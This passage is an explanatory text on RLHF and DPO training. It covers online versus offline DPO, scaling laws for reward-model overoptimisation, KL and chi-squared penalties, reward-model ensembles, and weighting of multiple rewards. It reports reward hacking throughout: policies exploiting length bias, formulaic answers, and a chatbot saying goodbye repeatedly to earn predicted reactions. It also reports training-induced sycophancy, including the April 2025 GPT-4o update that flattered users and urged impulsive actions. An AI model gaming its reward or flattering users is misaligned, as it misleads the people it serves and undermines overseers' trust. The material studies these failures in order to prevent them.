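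Both results fit the prediction, but they have other possible causes. A two-word summary gives the policy little room to drift from the answers in the dataset. And a reward model that isn't given the human-written summary may measure overlap with it poorly. The explanation also implies that the gap should disappear with enough comparisons, but the dataset was too small to show this.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that a DPO policy can learn to score correct answers above incorrect ones without learning to write them. The policy can score every correct answer at least δ above every incorrect one while raising the total probability of correct answers by no more than a factor of exp(δ/β), so a probability that was negligible at first can remain negligible. They therefore dispute a related idea, that a DPO policy is worse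 at judging answers because it must also learn to write correct ones.

One test of this used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. After training on pairs of valid and invalid routes, a 1-billion-parameter model could not write any valid routes, even though its implicit reward was higher for the valid route in 99.3% of pairs, compared with 98.0% for an ordinary reward model.

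Their alternative explanation is that the implicit reward depends on an answer's exact tokens, while an ordinary reward model scores its internal summary of the answer, which tends to be similar for answers with similar meanings. In one experiment, they trained both kinds to prefer agreement with a statement to disagreement, using four handwritten versions of each. Both were perfect on those versions. On paraphrases, the ordinary reward models stayed perfect, but the implicit ones were right only 2% of the time. On more realistic data, implicit rewards also did worse on paraphrased or translated answers, but they did as well or better when the subject changed, for example from chat to mathematics.

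A separate reward model often judges answers better than DPO's implicit one, but the reason remains unsettled. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) also reports that explicit preference models classified generated answers more accurately than DPO's implicit one. Whichever explanation is right, robustness to paraphrase is useful in a model that labels a policy's answers, because the policy constantly produces new wordings.

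### How fresh the answers need to be

Swamy and colleagues sampled their "online" answers in one batch before training, so the answers became outdated as the policy changed. To measure how much this matters, Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied how often they copied the policy's latest weights to the model that generated the answers. Offline training never updated that model, so all the answers came from the starting model. Online training updated it at every step, and semi-online training updated it every 5, 10 or 100 steps. The team also ran GRPO online.

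For mathematics, an automatic check marked answers as correct or incorrect, and each pair contained one of each. For chat, a public reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored answers to 1,000 prompts from WildChat, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt formed a pair. The table gives accuracy on two mathematics tests and scores on two chat tests judged by AI models.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
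|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 5 steps | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| Online GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Training on newly generated answers mattered more than the choice of algorithm. Moving from offline to online DPO added 5 points on Math500, 30 on AlpacaEval and 12 on Arena-Hard. Replacing online DPO with GRPO changed Math500 by less than a point, and each algorithm scored higher on one of the two chat tests. In mathematics, updating the copy of the model that generates answers every 100 steps gave the full benefit. In chat, where 32 steps covered all the prompts, an interval of 100 made training too unstable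 to use.

Some of the chat gains probably come from reward hacking. Athene-RM-8B gives higher scores to long answers, and the online and semi-online policies produced increasingly long ones. Lanchantin and colleagues used a length-adjusted reward to choose which checkpoints to test, and the AlpacaEval score corrects for length, but neither removes the bias from training. All the runs started from the same model, so the gains may differ in size for other models.

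Online DPO needs more computing resources than offline DPO. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) places it between offline DPO and PPO because it needs a reward model but no value model. It trains on only two answers per prompt, whereas GRPO uses the whole group of answers. Semi-online training is more efficient than online training because many machines can write answers in parallel without waiting for each update. Online training can also fail in ways that offline DPO avoids. On mathematics, answers could suddenly become very short if the reference model stayed frozen, so the reference model may need to be updated along with the copy that writes the answers.

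### When offline DPO is enough

Despite these results, developers of strong open models still use offline DPO, usually between SFT and reinforcement learning, where it only has to provide a better starting point with little compute. Ettinger and colleagues found that controlling the length of the answers in Olmo 3's comparisons lowered benchmark scores immediately after DPO, but made the later reinforcement learning more reliable and produced a better final model. A developer who plans further training should therefore not choose the DPO checkpoint by its benchmark scores alone.

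Results depend heavily on the choice of pairs. Ettinger and colleagues updated an older dataset with answers from better models, but the results did not improve. Pairs with a clear difference in quality did help, which fits the finding that similar answers cause displacement. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the final mixture had 125,000 pairs that matched a strong model's answer with a weak model's, 125,000 that a GPT model judged, and 10,000 from longer conversations.

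Training on these pairs can also teach a model traits that nobody selected for. The same paper found that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 agreed sycophantically with users more than twice as often after DPO, and that later reinforcement learning did not undo this. Training only on the GPT-judged pairs produced less sycophancy than training only on the strong-against-weak pairs. If the preferred answers all come from one model, the policy may learn that model's habits along with its strengths.

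The form of the loss can also matter. For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues tried standard DPO, a variant called SimPO and length-normalised DPO, and only length-normalised DPO improved on their starting checkpoint overall. It divides each answer's log-ratio by its number of tokens, so that long answers don't dominate the margin just because they have more terms to add up. This makes the log-ratios much smaller, so β has to be larger. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* uses a β of 5 for length-normalised DPO, which would hold the policy very close to the reference model in standard DPO.

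Offline DPO is most attractive when generating new answers is expensive. *OffSeeker* (2026) describes a research agent for which online training would have been costly. Its developers had the SFT model attempt each task several times, paired the two best attempts with the two worst, and trained on about 21,000 such pairs. Offline DPO also suits small corrections. In a study by He and colleagues, a DPO policy won more comparisons than a GRPO policy at the same low KL divergence from the reference model. They suggest that learning directly from people's choices helps while the policy still writes answers like those in the dataset.

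Online training is the better choice when the policy has to change a lot, when answers are long, and when there is a verifiable reward or a reward model that is accurate on the policy's answers. If the reward model is poor, sampling new answers only gives the policy more chances to exploit the reward model's errors, and a short offline run on human comparisons may work better.

A developer who already has an offline DPO policy can test with little effort whether online training is worth building. The developer first trains a reward model on the same comparisons that trained the policy. The policy then writes a batch of new answers, the reward model picks the best and worst for each prompt, and the developer runs DPO once more on those pairs. Swamy and colleagues improved their policies this way without collecting any new comparisons, though people should still judge the result.

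## Deciding how far to optimise

With PPO, GRPO or DPO, the developer has to decide how far the policy should move from the reference model. Stopping too soon misses some of the improvement that the comparisons could support. Going too far causes overoptimisation, in which the proxy reward keeps rising while the quality people want falls. The usual training log records only the proxy reward, so it appears to show steady progress even while quality falls.

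### How a rare flaw takes over

Suppose a reference model gives one of three answers to a prompt. A is useless, B is good, and C is a harmful answer that the reward model badly overrates.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the reference model | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Proxy reward | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| True value | 0 | 1 | −1 |

With a KL coefficient β of 1, the earlier formula for the best policy multiplies the probabilities of A, B and C by 1, 2.7 and 20 before rescaling. With β = 0.25, the factors are 1, 55 and about 163,000.

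| β | A | B | C | Average proxy reward | Average true value | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60% | 39% | 1% | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 2 | 47% | 50% | 3% | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 32% | 57% | 11% | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 8% | 38% | 54% | 1.99 | −0.15 | 1.97 |
| 0.25 | under 0.1% | 1% | 99% | 2.97 | −0.97 | 4.48 |

At first the policy mostly shifts probability from the useless answer to the good one, and the true value rises to a peak of 0.48 near β = 1.3. After that, probability moves from both answers to C. The proxy reward rises at every step.

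Testing the reward model on ordinary answers would probably not reveal the problem. The proxy reward and the true value have a correlation of 0.72 across the reference model's answers. A sample of 50 answers would contain no C about 60% of the time, and without C the reward model looks perfect. Shapira and colleagues show that rare answers with extremely high scores can similarly reverse the effect of training on a trait such as sycophancy, so that light optimisation makes it rarer but strong optimisation makes it more common.

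The damage also depends on the optimisation method. Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores, so it makes no difference whether C scores 3 or 300. With n = 6, C is among the candidates only 6% of the time, and the average true value is 0.84, far above the peak for the KL-penalised policy. With n = 100, C is among them 63% of the time, and the average falls to −0.27.

### Measuring the rise and fall

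Drawing this curve for a real model would take a huge number of human judgements, because each point needs enough of them to detect a small change in quality. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense by replacing people with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they treated as the "gold" standard. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. As they optimised policies against a proxy, most of them with 1.2 billion parameters, they could cheaply check the gold score at any point.

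The gold score rose and then fell, with both best-of-n and PPO. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that these formulas fit the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are coefficients fitted to the measurements, and this β is not the KL coefficient. Roughly, α describes how quickly quality improves at first and β how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The second formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small changes.

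For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain in the first formula is greatest at d = α/(2β) = 2, where the KL divergence is 4 and n is about 147. The gain falls to zero at d = 4, which would take about 24 million samples.

| n | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
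| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 0.66 |

Sixteen samples already give 90% of the possible gain, so with these coefficients there is little reason to pay for 147.

For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and falls to zero at e ≈ 2.7 times that distance. Relative to the peak, the curve has the same shape whatever the coefficients. Stopping at half the peak distance gives 85% of the greatest gain, while continuing to twice the peak distance gives only 61%. In these experiments, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If quality peaks at step 1,000, stopping at step 700 loses about 5% of the gain. A developer who is unsure where the peak lies should therefore stop early.

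PPO and best-of-n can't share a KL limit, because PPO's KL divergence was far higher than best-of-n's at the same level of improvement and at the same level of overoptimisation. Some changes to a policy increase its KL divergence without affecting any reward, and a targeted change that adds little KL divergence can alter its behaviour a great deal.

With larger proxies, gold scores rose higher and declined less. More comparisons helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped substantially, but going over the same ones four times brought no improvement. Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher score and gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

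One question in the paper is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A 12-million-parameter proxy ranked "A sponge" highest of 10 answers and a description of a tornado highest of 100. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. With 30,000 samples, the highest-ranked answer was about potholes, and the gold model scored it 0.55, higher than the sponge. The gold model is itself an imperfect judge, so the experiment measures how far a proxy departs from the source of its labels. It doesn't measure the errors people would make when labelling, such as accepting a convincing false answer.

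### Overoptimisation under DPO

A policy can get worse with further DPO training, even though DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They trained with DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC, using seven values of the KL coefficient for each. They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

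For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. With a weak KL constraint, the 6.9-billion-parameter policies often performed best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. A developer who trains for one full pass and saves only the final model would miss the best version. The smallest model moved furthest from its reference, and its win rate fell almost immediately. IPO, which aims for a fixed margin between the two answers instead of always rewarding a wider one, kept the policy closer to its reference, and the win rate fell less.

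Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula also fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. A quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the data don't show that the formula needs its logarithm. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline, and may have made it worse. Neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward showed which checkpoints were good.

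The cause is probably different from the one in PPO, where the policy learns to produce answers that the reward model overrates. With DPO, more training can worsen likelihood displacement, moving more probability to answers that no rater has compared.

### When quality keeps rising

An imperfect reward model doesn't always cause a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the simplest case, in which the proxy equals the true reward plus a constant. Every score is wrong, but the order of the answers and the gaps between them are right, so optimisation does no harm.

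Random errors need not cause a decline either. Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Gao and colleagues show that if an answer's proxy score is s above average, its true reward is on average

s × Var(true) / [Var(true) + Var(noise)]

above average. If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 2 points above average is really 1 point better. The proxy exaggerates every improvement, but a higher score still means a better answer. Since the gold scores in their experiments did fall, the proxies must have had errors of another kind. They mainly blame answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may always have been better in the comparisons, while the policy's answers are longer than any of those.

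In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) study best-of-n and the ideal KL-penalised policy. They prove, under assumptions about how the policy's distribution changes, that the true reward has at most one turning point as optimisation increases. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Under these assumptions, a reward that has risen and started to fall will not rise again. A real training run may not meet the assumptions, and an average over many prompts can have several peaks even if each prompt has only one.

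Their method for finding the turning point, HedgeTune, needs some answers that have both a proxy score and a trusted score. It then adjusts n, or the temperature in soft best-of-n, which picks among the n answers at random but favours high scores. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) finds that always taking the top answer is best when the proxy has no error, but that some intermediate temperature is better when the proxy has some error.

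### What the KL penalty can and cannot do

The KL penalty is the standard protection against overoptimisation. It limits how far the policy moves but does not make the reward model more accurate. Gao and colleagues varied the KL coefficient and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. A penalty made the run settle at a smaller distance, much as stopping it sooner would have. At a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably raise the gold score. They warn that the result may be sensitive to other training settings.

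A very small KL penalty coefficient may have almost no effect. Bai and colleagues used 0.001, and since the KL divergence was usually below 100, the penalty usually reduced the reward by less than 0.1. They thought it might be unnecessary. A large coefficient can limit improvement. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, 2023) repeated the gold-model experiment with open models and reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among raters. With a single reward model, they needed a coefficient of 0.2 to stop the decline, which also prevented much of the improvement.

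A penalty is still convenient because it lets the run settle at some distance from the starting model, so the developer doesn't have to stop training at exactly the right step. But β determines that distance, so the developer has to check the choice of β against real quality.

The KL penalty can fail completely when reward errors have a heavy tail, which means that the chance of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a policy can then earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference model, while being no better than that model.

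Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t². The reference model then produces an error above 1,000 in one answer in a million. A policy that does so in 1% of answers gains at least 10 points of average proxy reward, at a KL divergence of about 0.08. A policy can gain the same 10 points by producing errors above a million in only one answer in 100,000, which lowers the divergence to about 0.00015. Now suppose the tail is light, with the chance of an error above t equal to e^(−t). Raising errors above 1,000 to 1% of answers would require a KL divergence of 9.9, and producing larger errors instead would not reduce the divergence needed for the same gain.

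Kwa and colleagues prove the opposite for light-tailed errors that are independent of true quality. If true quality has no upper bound, weakening the penalty raises it without limit. They tested two open reward models and found scores that looked roughly normal, which suggests light tails. They also searched for token sequences that one of the models, Starling 7B, would overrate. The highest-scoring sequence got 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

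This is reassuring about the catastrophic case, but only for two models. The independence assumption is harder to defend, as the authors accept, because reward models make systematic errors about particular kinds of answer. Limiting the range of the reward rules out the catastrophic case but not ordinary overoptimisation. In the three-answer example, no score is above 3, yet the true value still falls to −0.97.

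### Stronger penalties and robust training

Some other measures of distance increase more than the KL divergence when a policy makes a rare answer common. One is the χ² divergence, which is the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² over the reference model's answers. In the heavy-tailed example, both policies have a χ² divergence of about 100, so looking for rarer errors no longer reduces the divergence needed for the gain. In the three-answer example, lowering β from 1 to 0.25 multiplies the KL divergence by 16 and the χ² divergence by 82.

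*Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) cites a proof that a χ² penalty gives guarantees that a KL penalty cannot. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves a similar result for the Rényi divergence, which, like χ², weights large changes more heavily than KL does. For a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, limiting this divergence also limits how far the reward can be inflated.

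Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, arrive at a χ² penalty from a different direction. They assume only that the true reward has a correlation of r with the proxy across the reference policy's behaviour. Training then looks for the policy that does best under the worst reward function that fits this description. If both rewards are measured in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy, the gain in true reward is at least

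r m − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − m²)

where m is the new policy's average proxy reward. The first term is the improvement that the proxy promises, reduced because the correlation is imperfect. The second is the most that the uncorrelated part of the true reward could take away.

In the three-answer example, r is 0.72. At β = 1, m is 0.86 and χ² is 1.17, which guarantees a gain of at least 0.16 standard deviations, or 0.08 in the original units. The policy gains exactly this minimum because C is as bad as the correlation allows. At β = 0.25, the lower limit is a loss of 1.35, and the policy loses that much. A developer who knew r could therefore have seen that β = 0.25 was unsafe. But estimating r requires trusted judgements of a sample of answers, and a sample without C would have given a correlation of 1.

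Liu and colleagues tested their method in five simulated environments, where its worst-case results were better than those of an earlier method with a simpler χ² penalty. They didn't train language models. The method gives up some of the gain whenever the proxy is better than the worst case, so it makes most sense where a bad outcome would be much worse than a missed improvement.

### Combining several reward models

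A more direct remedy is to make the reward harder to exploit. Suppose three reward models score a flawed answer at 3, 0.2 and 0.1, and all three score a good answer at 1. Averaging still favours the flawed answer, at 1.1. Taking the lowest score puts the good answer ahead, because the flawed answer then gets 0.1. Subtracting half the variance from the average also puts the good answer ahead, because the flawed answer then gets 0.2.

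Coste and colleagues tried all three rules with ensembles of five reward models, identical except for the random seed used in fine-tuning. With best-of-n and noisy labels, averaging still led to overoptimisation, but the two cautious rules showed none up to n = 12,500. Final gold scores under all three rules were up to about 75% higher than with a single reward model. With PPO, the cautious rules reduced the decline, and adding a KL coefficient of 0.01, a twentieth of what a single reward model needed, prevented it with no notable loss of performance.

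In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preference data. They trained five T5 language models from scratch with different random seeds and fine-tuned each into five reward models per task. The 25 reward models for a task had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons, but two from different base models ranked different answers best out of 16 more than half the time. Reward models that shared a base model agreed more, and so shared more mistakes.

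Ensembles of reward models built on different base models worked better than those that differed only in fine-tuning, and both worked better than a single reward model. But neither kind eliminated reward hacking. Policies rewarded for factual summaries wrote very short ones, policies rewarded for summary quality wrote long ones, and assistants began giving formulaic answers. Every reward model in the ensemble gave higher scores to outputs with these features, so the problem did not show up in either the average or the lowest score.

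Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give both findings a theoretical basis. They prove that the shortfall in true reward can grow exponentially with the size of the reward errors and with 1/β. A large enough ensemble of reward models gives the same result as the true reward if the models' errors average out to zero, but adding more models does not remove an error they all share.

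An ensemble is worth having when the reward models differ in their base model or training data. Five copies trained with different seeds are easier to produce but work less well. Before taking the lowest score, the developer has to put the models' scores on a common scale, because each model may have added a different constant to its scores for a prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed this by adding a small term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

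### Held-out reward models and early stopping

A second reward model can also help check for over-optimisation. Bai and colleagues split their comparison data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They trained policies against the first model and scored the policies' answers with the second as a held-out test. The two scores agreed early in training, but later the second model's score fell below the first's. Larger reward models were more robust to this than smaller ones.

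The gap shows that the policy has started to exploit quirks of the first model. It can appear while the held-out score is still rising, so a developer can use the gap as a warning and a falling held-out score as a reason to stop. Neither signal replaces human judgement. When Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare versions of a policy from different stages of training, the improvement didn't match what the preference models predicted.

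This check can miss errors that the two reward models share, as Eisenstein and colleagues explain. Bai and colleagues' two models probably shared some, because their base models were trained on the same data. In the T5 experiments, reward models overrated answers chosen by another reward model with the same base model, compared with reward models built on other base models. A held-out reward model should therefore start from a different base model, preferably from another developer, and be trained on different comparisons.

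It also helps to compare the reward model's scores for the policy's answers with its scores for the answers in the original comparisons. In one of Bai and colleagues' runs, the policy's harmlessness scores had reached the extreme upper end of the range in the original data, where few comparisons supported them, while its helpfulness scores were still well inside the range. The policy was overoptimised on harmlessness prompts and probably underoptimised on helpfulness prompts, which an overall average would have hidden.

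Early stopping only works if the developer has saved earlier versions of the policy. A reasonable plan is to save a version at regular intervals of d and have people compare a few of these versions on the same prompts. Small differences between neighbouring versions will mostly be noise. If two versions are too similar in quality to rank, the earlier one is the better choice, since it has moved less and going too far does more harm than stopping too early.

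### Collecting fresh comparisons

Stopping limits the damage from a reward model's errors, while new comparisons can correct them. If raters see answer C and reject it, the next reward model no longer gives it a score of 3. Gao and colleagues extend their formula to this case. If a developer covers the same total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the predicted gain becomes

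R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

With α = 1 and β = 0.4, a single stage peaks at d = 4.5 with a gain of 1.8. Splitting the same distance into two stages would raise the gain to 3.0, assuming that each new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances simply add up. The formula must fail once the stages become very short. Splitting also helps only with errors that grow with distance. Random noise in the scores reduces the gain as much in the second stage as in the first.

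An experiment by Bai and colleagues supports the general idea. They trained each reward model on the same amount of data, about 44,000 comparisons, and crowdworkers preferred the policy whose reward model had seen an even mixture of early and later answers. However, the final preference model was less accurate on later rounds. It was right on 74% of held-out pairs from the first round, 70% from the second and 67% from the last.

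Reinforcement learning also makes a policy's answers less varied, so Bai and colleagues collected answers from several versions of the policy at once. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other and end up with the same blind spots. New comparisons can only correct errors that the raters notice.

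### Setting a budget before training

Theory from 2026 offers some help with the starting choice of β. The formula for the best policy only reweights the reference model's answers, so a developer can estimate that policy's quality without training it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive an estimator on this principle. In its simplest form, the developer samples many answers from the reference model, gives each a proxy score r and a trusted score v, and computes

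predicted quality = sum of v exp(r/β) / sum of exp(r/β)

for several values of β. This is how the three-answer table was calculated.

The estimate is most useful for mild optimisation, because at low β nearly all the weight falls on the few highest-scoring answers, and answers missing from the sample have no effect on it. Real training also falls short of the ideal. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that, on a safety task and a summarisation task, best-of-n came close to the greatest possible reward for its KL divergence, while PPO, GRPO and DPO were well below it.

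The number of comparisons also limits how far it makes sense to go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove that the average gain can't exceed

σ √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

where K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the second quantity, moving further can't raise this limit, but it still gives the policy more room to exploit errors. Because of the logarithm, ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence. If p is 1, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the limit on the gain by about 11%.

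To test this, they used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label up to 300,000 pairs and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. √log M fitted the rise in the best gold score almost exactly, while M and √M fitted it much less well. When they added noise that changed about a third of the labels, √log M and log M fitted about equally well.

The result is more useful for adjusting a budget than for setting an initial one, because nobody knows p for a real collection of prompts. Aouad and colleagues also used best-of-n sampling and reweighting instead of training policies. PPO uses more KL divergence for the same improvement, so the 2.3 figure doesn't apply to it directly.

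Best-of-n lets a developer delay part of this decision, because n can change after training, but the model must write n answers to every request. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) argues on economic grounds for delaying such choices when objectives may change, since RLHF concentrates the model on one fixed weighting of them. A developer could train the policy only a short distance from the starting model, then use best-of-n with a small n for the requests where quality matters most. The developer would still need to test both steps together, because selecting among the policy's answers with the same reward model optimises further against the same errors.

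## Combining several reward signals

Reinforcement learning needs a single number for each answer, but developers usually want several things from a model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists some of what the rewards used to train ChatGPT measure: whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (the company's published rules for how its models should behave), and whether users like them. Each can have its own reward model or automatic check. When two rewards favour different answers, the way the developer combines them determines which answer the policy learns to give.

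### Weights, scales and spread

The simplest combination is a weighted sum. With a main reward and a reward for user approval, where approval has weight w,

total = (1 − w) × main reward + w × user approval

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a business plan with a serious flaw. A blunt, correct answer scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0.2 on approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, the totals are 1 − 0.8w for the blunt answer and 0.6 + 0.3w for the flattering one. These are equal when 1.1w = 0.4, so the flattering answer scores higher once approval has more than about 36% of the weight.

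The last column of the table applies the earlier formula for the best policy, with β = 0.1 and a reference model that is equally likely to write either answer.

| Weight on approval | Blunt answer's total | Flattering answer's total | How often the policy flatters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 2% |
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 14% |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 82% |

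Flattery is already common before approval reaches 36% of the weight, and around that point a modest change in the weight changes the policy's behaviour a lot.

A weight means little unless the rewards are on a common scale. If the approval model gave scores three times as large, 0.6 and 2.7, the flattering answer would win at a weight of only 16%.

The influence of each reward also depends on how much its scores vary among the answers the policy currently writes. Suppose the policy already does well on the main reward, so those scores have a standard deviation of only 0.02, while approval scores have one of 0.2. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the weighted standard deviations are 0.018 for the main reward and 0.020 for approval, so approval has slightly more influence on the updates despite its much smaller weight. This can happen partway through a run without anyone changing a setting, so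 logging the mean and standard deviation of each reward separately is useful.

### Changing only the weight

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's test of how changing a reward's weight affects a model. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can add a heart emoji, called a Love reaction, to a message, but they do so for only about 0.1% of messages. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples to predict these reactions, then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and only the weight on predicted Love reactions differed. Each reward had its own set of prompts, so the weights balanced separate training tasks instead of adding up scores for the same answer.

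They then assigned users at random to one of the three versions, with at least a million prompts for each. The changes in the table are relative to the version with no weight on Love reactions.

| Weight on Love reactions | Love reactions received | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Safety scores also fell, by similar amounts for both weights. The helpfulness figures are changes in a reward model's score, whose zero point is arbitrary, so −16% does not mean answers were 16% less useful. The 9.7% gain is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%.

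The answers became more cheerful and contained about half as many follow-up questions, but their length hardly changed. People often give a Love reaction as they end a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. At the highest weight, the model sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing.

Han and colleagues found that trying several weights effectively limited this problem, and they judged 0.1 a healthy balance. They also suggest counting predicted Love reactions only when an answer scores well on helpfulness. In the business-plan example with w = 0.5, ignoring approval when the main reward is below 0.8 would give the flattering answer a total of 0.30 and the blunt one 0.60. They did not test such a rule, and its success would depend on how accurately the helpfulness model scores poor answers.

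The reward model for Love reactions also sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because users rarely react warmly to a refusal. Filtering the training data barely helped, and Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to correct the bias. In such a system, lowering the weight on the safety reward would also weaken its correction of another reward's faults.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

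OpenAI faced a similar conflict in a released product. An update to GPT-4o, which reached ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025, made the model markedly more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The earlier example of the self-proclaimed god and prophet came from this version.

OpenAI had released five major updates to the model since May 2024. For each update, the company often tested many small changes to training independently, then combined them and evaluated the result. The April update included changes to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI says this signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

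OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had seemed an improvement when tested alone, "may have played a part" in the sycophancy when combined. It believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback can favour more agreeable answers, and OpenAI thinks it likely amplified the shift. Memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

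Several changes that are harmless individually could cause a problem together. Suppose the blunt answer starts 0.4 ahead, and each of three changes moves the totals 0.15 towards the flattering one. The blunt answer still leads by 0.25 with any one change and by 0.1 with any two. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.05, so testing each change alone would not reveal the problem.

Lambert puts more of the blame on the new reward, which he says overpowered the primary ones. His intuition is that reinforcement learning will always optimise whichever objective is easiest to improve. The example of a main reward that varies little shows one way this could happen. But OpenAI gave neither the weights nor the results of training without the new reward, so we can't tell from its account how much that reward contributed.

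The update looked good on most of the checks before release:

| Check | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| Evaluations on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good results, including on behaviour |
| A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the model "felt" slightly off; some were more concerned about its tone and style |
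| Evaluation of sycophancy | None in the release process |

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance. That work was not yet part of the release process, and the hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy.

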